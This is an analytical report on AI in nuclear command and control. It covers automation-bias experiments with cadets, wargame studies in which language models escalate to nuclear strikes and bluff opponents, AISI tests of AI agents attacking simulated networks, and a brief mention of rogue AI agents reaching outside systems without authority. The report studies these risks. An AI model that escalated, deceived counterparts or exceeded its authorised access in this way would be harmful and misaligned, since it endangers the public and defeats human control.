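Presidents have always depended on human aides who choose which reports to pass on and who write the options, sometimes with an outcome in mind. AI mainly makes the errors harder to catch. A president can ask a briefer what she left out, and can notice when two agencies disagree. If both agencies use the same model to condense their reports, they may agree only because the model made the same mistake in both, as can happen with two sensors when one model interprets both. Asking the model to explain itself may not help, because researchers can't yet tell how far a language model's stated reasons reflect the process that produced its answer.

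### Experiments on automation bias

How often people would catch such errors depends partly on the strength of their automation bias. Earlier research on this bias focused on aviation. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence from a military population.

They tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. The comparison group came from a survey of 9,000 adults that Horowitz and Kahn had run in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of its wings and tail, whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was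 right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

The researchers counted a trial as automation bias when a participant switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in a round easy enough to check by eye. This happened in 9.0% of the public's trials (143 of 1,592) and 3.9% of the cadets' trials (20 of 516). Those totals include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

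Military training may not explain the gap. In the practice rounds the public identified 52% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77%, so the public had more reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years later, and the researchers don't claim to have isolated the cause.

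The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which it calls algorithm aversion. This figure is probably far too high, because the count seems to include many trials in which participants already had the right answer and had nothing to change. The paper describes including only trials where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals don't fit that description. If 702 people each did five easy rounds and received AI advice in about 45% of them, there would be roughly 1,580 trials before any filtering, almost the same as the 1,592 in the results.

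Algorithm aversion can still be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

The most worrying result for nuclear advice is that cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the source had undergone extensive testing (8.5%) as when told that testing was still going on (4.6%). The advice was right or wrong at random, so these descriptions gave the cadets no information about whether to follow it, although Kahn and colleagues interpret the difference as well-calibrated trust. In most military work, a test record is a sound reason for trust. Nobody can compile a comparable record for nuclear crises, so official assurances about testing could create unwarranted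 trust in a model.

A tool's good record can also make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a tool had performed well through years of minor incidents, its users would have largely stopped checking it by the first serious nuclear crisis.

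These experiments differ greatly from a president's emergency conference. The cadets were students judging aircraft silhouettes, and their answers had no consequences. The design also could not capture cases in which people overlooked something because the software had not flagged it, as happens with the missing report on the exercise. It captured only cases in which people acted on bad advice. Leaders may also differ from cadets. Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias followed a pattern similar to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject are the most overconfident. A head of government who has attended a few briefings on AI may be in that position.

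Training also can't correct bad rules. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require officers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior commanders who wrote them, and an officer who follows them is not showing automation bias.

### Language models in simulated crises

A separate line of research examines what language models would recommend, usually by having them play national leaders. Rivera and colleagues published the best-known early study in January 2024. In each game, eight fictional nations, all run by copies of the same model, interacted over 14 turns, each representing a day. The researchers tried five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. On each turn a nation could take up to three actions besides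 sending messages. The 27 possible actions ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. Games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. The researchers calculated an escalation score from the severity of the actions.

All five models escalated to some extent, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. The escalation was often sudden and hard to predict. The nations tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models' stated reasons for escalating included deterrence and the advantage of striking first. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so the study is now more useful for its method than as evidence of how current models behave.

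*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a game built around nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. The models led two fictional states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more warheads and the other with a larger army. The seven scenarios included a test of alliance credibility, a race for minerals, the fear of a first strike and a threat to the regime's survival.

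Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. They also announced what they intended to do, and could lie. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one without telling the opponent that it was unintended. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained "territory" in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

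Press coverage of the study centred on the figure of 95% but differed on what it measured. Payne's university, King's College London, announced that the models had threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported at least one tactical nuclear detonation in 20 of the 21 games. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put tactical nuclear use at about 75%.

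The paper uses 95% for two different results. Both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and at least one side reached 450 or higher, on a hidden scale that gave each option a number up to 1,000, in the same percentage. Payne calls this band tactical nuclear use because the option at 450 is a limited nuclear strike. But the options at 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities, which a side could choose without having fired a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions that sides made such threats on their own three times. A nuclear strike therefore occurred in at most 20 of the 21 games, and perhaps somewhat fewer.

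| Highest level reached | Share of games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or higher) | 100% by at least one side, 95% by both | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" (450 or higher), including threats against cities | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850 or higher) | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | Three cases | 0% | 7% | 14% |

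The model columns show the share of each model's 14 games. On average, the models reached the tactical-use band in 76% of their games, which may be the source of Live Science's figure. Only one of the three cases of strategic nuclear war was a deliberate choice, made by Gemini. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, and the accident rule raised it to the top of the scale.

The most useful result for judging AI advice is that GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Without a deadline, it reached 450 in one of six games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached 450 in all eight games and won six. In one of these, it proposed several tactical nuclear strikes as a "controlled" move "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule then turned its choice into all-out nuclear war. An official who had tested the model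 only without deadlines would have concluded that it was cautious, perhaps too cautious.

No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was returning its forces to where they had been before the crisis, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Opponents backed down after only about a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

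*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) replaced long games with single questions, which allowed a much larger test. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that has worked on language-model systems for the US military. Two international relations experts wrote the benchmark's 151 scenarios. Half concern escalation, and the rest cover arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons and efforts to prevent it. In the escalation scenarios, the model advises a real nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Each of eight models answered 9,514 versions of the questions five times, giving about 380,000 answers. The questions have no correct answer, so the main measure is how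 often a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

That share ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Being cautious in one area did not make a model cautious in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "no escalation" more often than any other model, but it also chose nuclear use most often, and it declined to cooperate in 69% of its answers on arms control.

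GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, which seem to give opposite impressions of it, partly because they count nuclear use differently. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one such choice. For 95% of games to include one, the chance per choice would have to be about 9%. Counting by game therefore makes a fairly uncommon choice look almost universal. But the models also seem to have been more willing to use nuclear weapons in Payne's games than in the benchmark, and the design of the games suggests why.

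### Invented stakes and unstable answers

Payne's rules reward escalation. A side gains territory by choosing a more extreme action than its opponent, and it loses some of its forces in nuclear strikes but no cities or people unless the game reaches the top of the escalation scale. The scenarios also encourage escalation. In the first-strike scenario, each leader reads in the briefing that the side that strikes first will probably survive, and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In the mineral race, whoever holds more territory at the deadline takes everything. A human player who wanted to win would also have good reason to escalate. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings.

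Payne acknowledges a further weakness in the deadline result. The scenarios in the games with deadlines differed from those in the games without, and included the threats of annihilation and regime collapse. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to those threats as much as to the deadline. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

None of the three studies had people play the same games. Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but without nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Emery of computer-assisted wargames from before language models. It found that heavily automated games led to nuclear use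 more often, possibly because the programs did not account for the non-material harms of war. These comparisons give some reason to expect models to be more aggressive than people, but they don't establish that current models are more likely than experienced officials to recommend nuclear use.

The evidence of instability is stronger, because it does not depend on whether the stakes seemed real. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, when a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The figure was 42% for DeepSeek and 13% for Gemini. The benchmark used a setting that lets a model's answers vary at random. A stricter setting would probably make them more consistent, but it would only hide the problem, because the model would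 repeat one of several answers it might equally have given.

The wording of the question also affects the models' answers. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points, GPT-5.2's by 4.2 and GLM's by 4.1. The other five models showed no significant change. In a real crisis, such sentences could easily come from a summary written by a model earlier in the process. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

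Changing the country being advised had a larger effect. Averaged over all eight models, the share of nuclear answers was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. The difference may not be a bias, because a good adviser would take each country's strategy into account, and Pakistan's, for example, relies on threatening early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The difference would be a problem if a government used the same model to predict what an adversary would do, because the model might exaggerate how likely some states were to threaten nuclear use and so encourage the government to act first.

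There is no public evidence that any state uses a language model for advice on nuclear use. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but added that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. In 2023 the Pentagon tested five language models on military planning in a simulated conflict, and an air force colonel on the team said that the military could deploy the technology very soon. A system for nuclear advice would probably differ from the models in these studies, because it would have its own instructions, classified documents and perhaps further training. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each such system separately.

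### Whether better analysis could calm a crisis

There is a serious case for using AI to advise leaders in a nuclear crisis, because leaders in past crises often knew too little, decided under great stress and misread the other side. A model can read every report on the day it arrives. In the missile launcher example, software that searched specifically for innocent explanations might find the report about last year's exercise in seconds, while an exhausted team of analysts might never find it. Rivera and colleagues list other benefits that supporters claim, including faster decisions, better communication between key people and less influence from emotion. The Vincennes disaster also fits the argument for AI, because the crew would have avoided it by believing the machine.

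Payne's games also provide some support for it. In one first-strike game, the briefing warned Claude that a nuclear attack was imminent. Claude responded that the intelligence had "significant gaps" and that acting on it might trigger the very war it was trying to prevent, and it opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. A president about to act on a mistaken warning would benefit from an adviser who made that argument. However, in another game with the same scenario, Gemini launched a full nuclear attack on the fourth turn. The advice a president received would depend on which model the government had bought, and possibly vary between runs of the same model.

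Good analysis also did not always lead to restraint. In one game Claude described a dangerous spiral in which any further escalation risked catastrophe, and on the same turn chose an expanded nuclear campaign because backing down would look weak. The models usually predicted their opponents' moves fairly well, but they could be badly wrong when a previously predictable opponent suddenly changed its behaviour, as may happen in a nuclear crisis. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of making threats without following through, shortly before GPT-5.2 made the choices that ended in all-out nuclear war.

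Supporters and critics also disagree about emotion. Calmer advice should help if fear and anger mainly distort a leader's judgement, but Payne thinks fear also restrains leaders and underpinned how Kennedy and Khrushchev responded to the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. The models in his games discussed nuclear strikes mostly as tools for gaining an advantage. A human leader receiving their advice would still be afraid, so the outcome would depend on whether the advice made the danger more vivid or made a nuclear option look manageable. The simulations can't settle this because they include no human leader, and the West Point experiment can't because its advice was about aircraft. Jensen and colleagues call for expert answers to the same scenarios and for studies of people and models working together. A useful study would give teams of experienced officials the same crisis with and without a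 model's help, and leave an important reassuring report out of some of the summaries to see who noticed.

Until someone runs such experiments, the case for AI advice is stronger for some tasks than for others. If a model finds a report that contradicts the prevailing view, advisers can read it and judge for themselves, but they wouldn't have time to check the model's ranking of the options. Governments could also get much of the benefit before a crisis. Payne's main proposal is to use models in research, to simulate thousands of crises and test theories of deterrence, provided that researchers first establish where the models reason like people and where they don't. Planners would then have months to find the mistakes, and they wouldn't need to include a model in the president's emergency conference.

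## Cyber intrusion, deception and unauthorised use

Even if a government kept AI out of its warning centres and its leader's briefings, an adversary could use AI to break into its nuclear network, falsify what officers see there, or imitate a foreign leader. A promise to keep AI out of one's own NC3 would not restrict these uses. The damage such an attack could do depends largely on whether the attacker must cause a launch directly or only mislead the people who can order one.

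### Barriers to unauthorised launch

Nuclear-armed states designed their safeguards against unauthorised use to stop rogue officers, thieves and spies. Under the two-person rule, nobody may handle a nuclear weapon or carry out a launch order alone. In an American underground launch centre, two officers each check the order and then turn their keys at the same time. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

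Coded locks, which American engineers call permissive action links, prevent a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that its crew does not normally hold. LeMay's secret 1950 agreement could have worked because no such locks existed then. Submarine missiles have traditionally relied more on crew procedures because a submarine may lose contact with the shore.

Authentication protects the launch order itself. The crew compares the codes in a launch message with codes it already holds under lock, and ignores the message if they do not match.

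*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) groups nuclear safeguards by purpose. Some ensure that forces obey only genuine orders. Others, which Torges calls containment, limit how much of the force one compromised part can reach.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | One crew member acting alone | A deception that fools both people |
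| Coded lock | Someone who has a weapon but no code | Someone with a valid code |
| Authentication | A forged or altered order | A genuine order based on false information |
| Containment | One compromised unit taking the rest of the force with it | A flaw in a component that all units share |

Another group of safeguards checks whether the order is sound, for example by requiring a second party's consent. Torges argues that leaders often resist these because they constrain them, while the other safeguards protect their control. The American system fits this pattern because the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. A president who has been deceived can therefore give an order that passes every check further down the chain of command, including the requirement that two officers turn the keys.

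### What AI attackers have managed in tests

The best public evidence of what AI can do to a network comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial survey to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

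In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished one test in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. A second test, "Cooling Tower", shows progress more clearly. It includes operational technology, the computers that run physical machinery. The earlier version of Mythos Preview never finished it because it got stuck in the ordinary computers on the way, but the newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

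In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above that trend. The spring results are therefore best treated as a minimum for what a well-equipped state can do now.

But the test networks were much easier targets than a military network. They were small, the models started with network access, and no defenders were watching. The models were also not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI says it cannot tell from these results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

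If the missing defenders had been present, with just a 5% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps, they would have noticed at least one step in roughly 81% of complete attacks, assuming the chances were independent. A criminal hacking a company might accept that risk, but a state intruding on a rival's nuclear network would have to consider that discovery alone could start a crisis.

The simulated networks also had no nuclear safeguards, such as a crew checking codes, a lock on a weapon or an air gap. An air gap makes initial access much harder, though not impossible. The results are therefore most relevant to the ordinary networks around NC3, such as those of contractors and maintenance depots, and have little bearing on its core.

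To cause a launch directly, an attacker would have to reach the right network, obtain valid codes, produce a message that crews accept, and get past any lock on the weapon. Skill at finding software flaws helps with the first step but does not reveal a code stored on paper in a safe. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, rates the command posts as the hardest cyber targets in the system, because an intruder would have to tap cables on the defender's own soil or intercept encrypted signals from within line of sight. Attacking the weapons themselves would mean infiltrating the supply chain for parts such as computer chips over many years. Schneider describes such an attack as a way to stop the other side from retaliating, rather than to fire its missiles.

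Public warnings can easily obscure this distinction. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Space Security and Stability* asserts that adversaries, including non-state actors, can now carry out cyberattacks that could disrupt nuclear command and early warning. Disruption is a serious danger, but it is far from an unauthorised launch, and the short statement gives no evidence that cyberattacks could cause either.

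It is unclear how long the core will stay this hard to reach. The United States is replacing much of its NC3, and the Federation of American Scientists' *On the precipice* (2026) points out that this work has received less attention from scholars and policymakers than the new missiles, bombers and submarines. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether the new networks will be as isolated as the old ones.

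### Blinding or falsifying the warning

An attacker who only wants to mislead a leader does not need to defeat the launch codes or the locks on the weapons. The early-warning system is the obvious target, and changes to its structure have made one part easier to defend and another easier to attack.

For most of the nuclear age, strategic warning depended on a few satellites, so losing one mattered a great deal. Schneider describes a newer network in which many more sensors send data to a small number of processing centres. These centres are the network's weak point. Attacking individual sensors now achieves little, because each type needs its own method of intrusion and software that compares many sources can often spot and discard the false one. AI makes the sensor layer sturdier, since it can help maintain a usable picture when some sensors fail.

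Schneider considers several ways of attacking such a centre. An intruder could shut down its electricity or cooling, but backup generators and manual controls would probably restore it soon. A brief outage is useful mainly to a state about to strike, so the victim would have good reason to interpret one as a sign of an imminent strike. An intruder could also attack the cables and radio links into the centre, though many of these require physical access. Schneider worries most about an intruder leaving everything running and changing the data.

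Three signs showed that the alarm of June 1980 was false: the missile counts were erratic, command posts received different numbers, and the sensors had detected nothing. A competent intruder faking a missile attack would avoid the first two by showing every command post the same raid, growing as a real one would. A model trained on recordings of exercises could help to create the false data. Officers could still see that the sensors had detected nothing, as long as they had a direct line from the sensors that the intruder did not control.

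False data could do harm even if nobody believed it. Schneider argues that small manipulations might lead officers to distrust everything on their screens, particularly when they don't understand the algorithms that process the data. A government might then put its forces on alert, or give commanders advance authority to launch in case it lost contact with them. Advance authority would remove some of the barriers to unauthorised use, so an attack on the warning system could weaken safeguards that the attacker could never have broken into.

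Schneider, however, writes that people have so far tended to be overly cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they know of cyber vulnerabilities. Schneider also reviews studies of real cyberattacks, wargames and surveys, which have found little sign that cyber operations make crises more violent. These findings are a good reason to doubt that one strange reading would lead to a launch, but they are weaker evidence about a nuclear crisis, because the real attacks in such studies were not attempts to blind a nuclear power that feared a first strike. An officer who suspects hackers may also dismiss a real warning.

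Separation would help with part of this problem. If a state did not use a trained model to process warning data, an intruder could not fool the model or tamper with its training. But an intruder can falsify the output of conventional software too. A literal ban would also take away AI tools that could help find the intruder.

### Fabricated messages and images

Leaders also form beliefs from material without authentication codes, such as intercepted calls, video footage and phone calls with other heads of government. AI can now imitate a person's voice or face convincingly. Schneider mentions that an intruder might insert such deepfakes into a military radio relay. An attacker may not need to break into any system to use them outside military networks.

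Suppose that during a confrontation an intelligence agency obtains a recording in which a rival general orders missile crews to prepare for launch. The voice matches the general's, but a third party that wants the two states to fight fabricated the recording. Launch crews in the agency's own country would not act on it, because it is not an order to them. Data from warning sensors would not expose the fake, because the sensors detect launches rather than preparations.

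The recording would be dangerous because it would change how officials interpreted the next ambiguous event. In the illustrative warning system, if it persuaded officials that attacks were a hundred times more likely, their estimate that a satellite alarm was real would rise from about 1% to about 50%. If an independent radar then detected nothing, the estimate would fall back to about 1%. The fake recording would therefore have most of its effect in the minutes before the radar could confirm or contradict the satellite. A government that planned to wait for the radar would be much harder to manipulate than one that acted on the first alarm.

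Ordinary checks would also help. Officials could call the supposed speaker back on a known line, ask where the recording came from, or look for movements that ought to accompany such an order. These checks take time, however, and officials in a crisis may give little weight to a rival's denial. A leader can also dismiss a genuine recording once everyone expects fakes. So far, the case that such deception could lead to nuclear use rests more on reasoning than on evidence. AISI's tests, for example, measured intrusion but not this kind of deception.

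### Networks shared by conventional and nuclear forces

An attack can also mislead a government unintentionally. Many satellites, radio links and processing centres serve both conventional and nuclear forces, which specialists call entanglement. In a conventional war between the United States and China, each side would want to disable the other's communications and sensors to win the fight. James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst whom Schneider quotes, warns that this could badly degrade either side's nuclear command. A government that saw its warning network failing in the middle of a war might conclude that a nuclear first strike was coming.

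AI could make it more likely that a cyberattack on conventional forces reaches nuclear systems by mistake. A human team that breaks into a military network may stop when it finds equipment it does not recognise. An AI agent told to disable an air-defence network might follow every connection it found, including one to a nuclear warning centre that the agent's operators did not know existed.

Schneider argues that the shape of a network affects which danger is greatest.

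| | A few large hubs with few routes between them | Many small nodes with many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Highest chance of inadvertent escalation | Highest chance of accidental use |
| Nuclear only | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resistant to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

These hypotheses come from network theory, not measurements. The lower left cell is surprising because giving nuclear forces their own network reduces the chance that a conventional attack will hit it by mistake, but also lets an attacker identify exactly which network to hit. If that network depends on a few hubs, a state might believe it could disable them and strike first. Schneider cites wargames in which cyber weapons made players overconfident, which is especially dangerous when the weapons threaten the other side's ability to retaliate. A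 separate nuclear network therefore also needs spare hubs and routes, which are the expensive part.

American plans have been moving towards more sharing. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a network linking all the services' sensors and forces. AI is central to the stage at which the network interprets incoming data. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 with the network. An AI model could then process data for nuclear commanders without anyone having installed it in a nuclear system.

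Analysts disagree about how much AI adds to these dangers. A 2025 report on AI and nuclear stability from CNAS, a Washington think tank, treats the entanglement of AI-enabled conventional systems with nuclear risk as a separate category. It argues that the danger in each case depends on the human role, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, which draws on interviews and a workshop, finds that military AI does not create fundamentally new vulnerabilities. It also finds that using AI in an attack does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold, because governments respond to the target, the damage and the casualties.

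If the Atlantic Council is right, blinding a warning satellite would be about equally alarming whether a person or an AI did it. A promise not to attack one another's nuclear warning and command systems at all would then do more good than a rule about using AI in such attacks. But the Atlantic Council also accepts that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for misperception. One example is the problem of working out who ordered an attack.

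### Attribution and the proposals of September 2026

A government that finds an intruder in its nuclear network has to decide quickly what it means. A rival may have ordered the intrusion, a third party may have staged it, or an AI agent may have gone beyond its instructions. AI agents reached outside systems without authority several times in 2026, and the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, gave "recent rogue AI incidents" as one reason for urgent talks between the United States and China. Such incidents make it more believable that an intrusion was an accident, but they also make it easier for a state that ordered one to claim that it was.

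American and Chinese experts had worked together on the wider problem for years. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) assembled unclassified knowledge about cyber threats to nuclear command so that the two countries could discuss them. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published a second group's proposals, specifically about AI, in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

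Sisson proposes that only humans should be authorised to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. According to The Straits Times, she reasons that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might not be able to tell the resulting attack from a deliberate one.

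The rule would cover one cause of an unintended crisis, but it would still permit a person to order an AI-enabled attack on a nuclear command network. The person who starts an attack also may not be able to control it, since an agent launched against one network could spread to another. And if both governments trusted the rule, each would have more reason to read any intrusion as deliberate, because a human was supposed to have approved it.

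Jiang's proposals would partly fill these gaps. Besides the red lines around nuclear use and nuclear command, he wants protection for civilian infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. His other main proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One side's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Over the hotline, a government could tell its rival that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

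Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* similarly argues for a channel reserved for time-sensitive incidents. Red lines are harder to agree on. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggested that the two governments define limits on AI-enabled cyber operations, but in July Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* judged this too much to expect from the next phase of their AI dialogue. Neither government had publicly endorsed Sisson's or Jiang's proposals by mid-September.

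A hotline also has to work in a crisis, and the existing military line between the two countries has a poor record. Chinese officials did not answer American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that they do not want to communicate until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Such a slow answer could still help a government that found an intruder in its network when tensions were low, but it would come too late if the government found the intruder during a missile alarm.

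## Automatic retaliation systems

A false alarm or a misleading briefing can start a nuclear war only if a person acts on it. A government could remove that last check by building a machine that retaliates when the country's leaders are dead or out of contact. Soviet engineers designed such a machine during the Cold War, and former Soviet officials have contradicted each other about whether it ever went into service.

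### What is known about Perimeter

David Hoffman, a historian of the Soviet arms programme, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation" in the late 1970s, meaning a strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation. NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party official who worked on defence, later said that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

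The Soviet response was Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Its main component is a small group of command rockets in heavily protected silos. In flight, these rockets broadcast launch orders to the country's remaining missiles, so the orders can get through even if an attack has destroyed the command posts and cables on the ground.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, summarise how the rest of the system works. Once someone has activated it, sensors monitor for the radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detect one, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the leadership. If the link is down, the system gives launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders are dead. According to Valery Yarynich, who helped to develop Perimeter, it would shut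 down if the link stayed open and no further signs of attack appeared for some time, probably 15 minutes to an hour.

In this account a person makes the final decision, but Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described a more automatic system in a December 1992 interview. The interview is in *Interviews and Discussions with Cold-War Era Planners and Analysts*, a collection of testimony gathered for the Pentagon. Korobushin said that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the command rockets, with "no need for anyone to push a button". When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might set the system off, he said that it was switched off and that officials would activate it only in a crisis.

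Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told the same interviewer that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger but that it "was never realized". According to his testimony in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull's *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), the head of his institute and the party secretary for military industry both approved the design. Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, who had told the Americans that the trigger existed.

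Other witnesses disagree about whether the system was automatic. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) quotes General Andrian Danilevich, who said that the Soviets considered automatic triggers "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them. Kataev agreed with Korobushin, but he took part in Korobushin's interview, which was held in Kataev's office, so their accounts may not be independent. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, also concluded that the system was automatic after interviewing Russian scientists. The Independent reported his evidence of a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence observed a communications rocket and then, 40 minutes later, an SS-18 missile fired by remote control. The test is good evidence that a rocket could pass on a launch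 order, but it doesn't show whether a person or a sensor would launch that rocket.

The version with people in the bunker seems more likely, because the designer of the trigger said his superiors had rejected it, and Yarynich and Hoffman both describe officers making the last decision. It is also unclear what remains of the system. The Russian news agency Interfax reported in the headline of an interview with Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, that Perimeter had been modernised, according to Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*. No public document shows what the modernisation involved, or whether it included AI.

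### How certain retaliation could buy time

Perimeter may have been meant to restrain Soviet leaders as well as American ones. Korobushin said satellites would detect an American attack about 30 minutes before impact and radar would confirm it about 14 minutes before. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, which left leaders more than ten minutes to decide. A leader who waited for proof might die before giving the order. Yarynich, quoted in Warfare Sims' *Perimeter, again*, said the system would have let such a leader wait, because the country could retaliate even if the warning was true and Moscow was destroyed.

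A simple model shows the effect. Let q be the chance that a warning is real and s the chance that the country could still retaliate if its leader waited. Suppose the leader considers a mistaken launch exactly as bad as a failure to retaliate. Launching at once has a 1 − q chance of being a mistake, while waiting has a q × (1 − s) chance of leaving an attack unanswered. The leader should launch only if:

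q > 1 / (2 − s)

If the country had only a 20% chance of being able to retaliate later, the leader would launch on any warning more than 56% likely to be real. If a system like Perimeter raised that chance to 90%, the threshold would rise to 91%. Most leaders would presumably consider a mistaken launch much worse than a failure to retaliate, which would raise both thresholds.

Perimeter also relies on better evidence than a satellite alarm. None of the four well-known false alarms involved a nuclear explosion, so a system that waited for one would not have launched in any of them. However, a single explosion near Moscow, perhaps from an accident or an unauthorised launch, could meet both of Perimeter's main conditions by setting off the sensors and cutting the link to the leadership. The officers in the bunker would then be the only safeguard.

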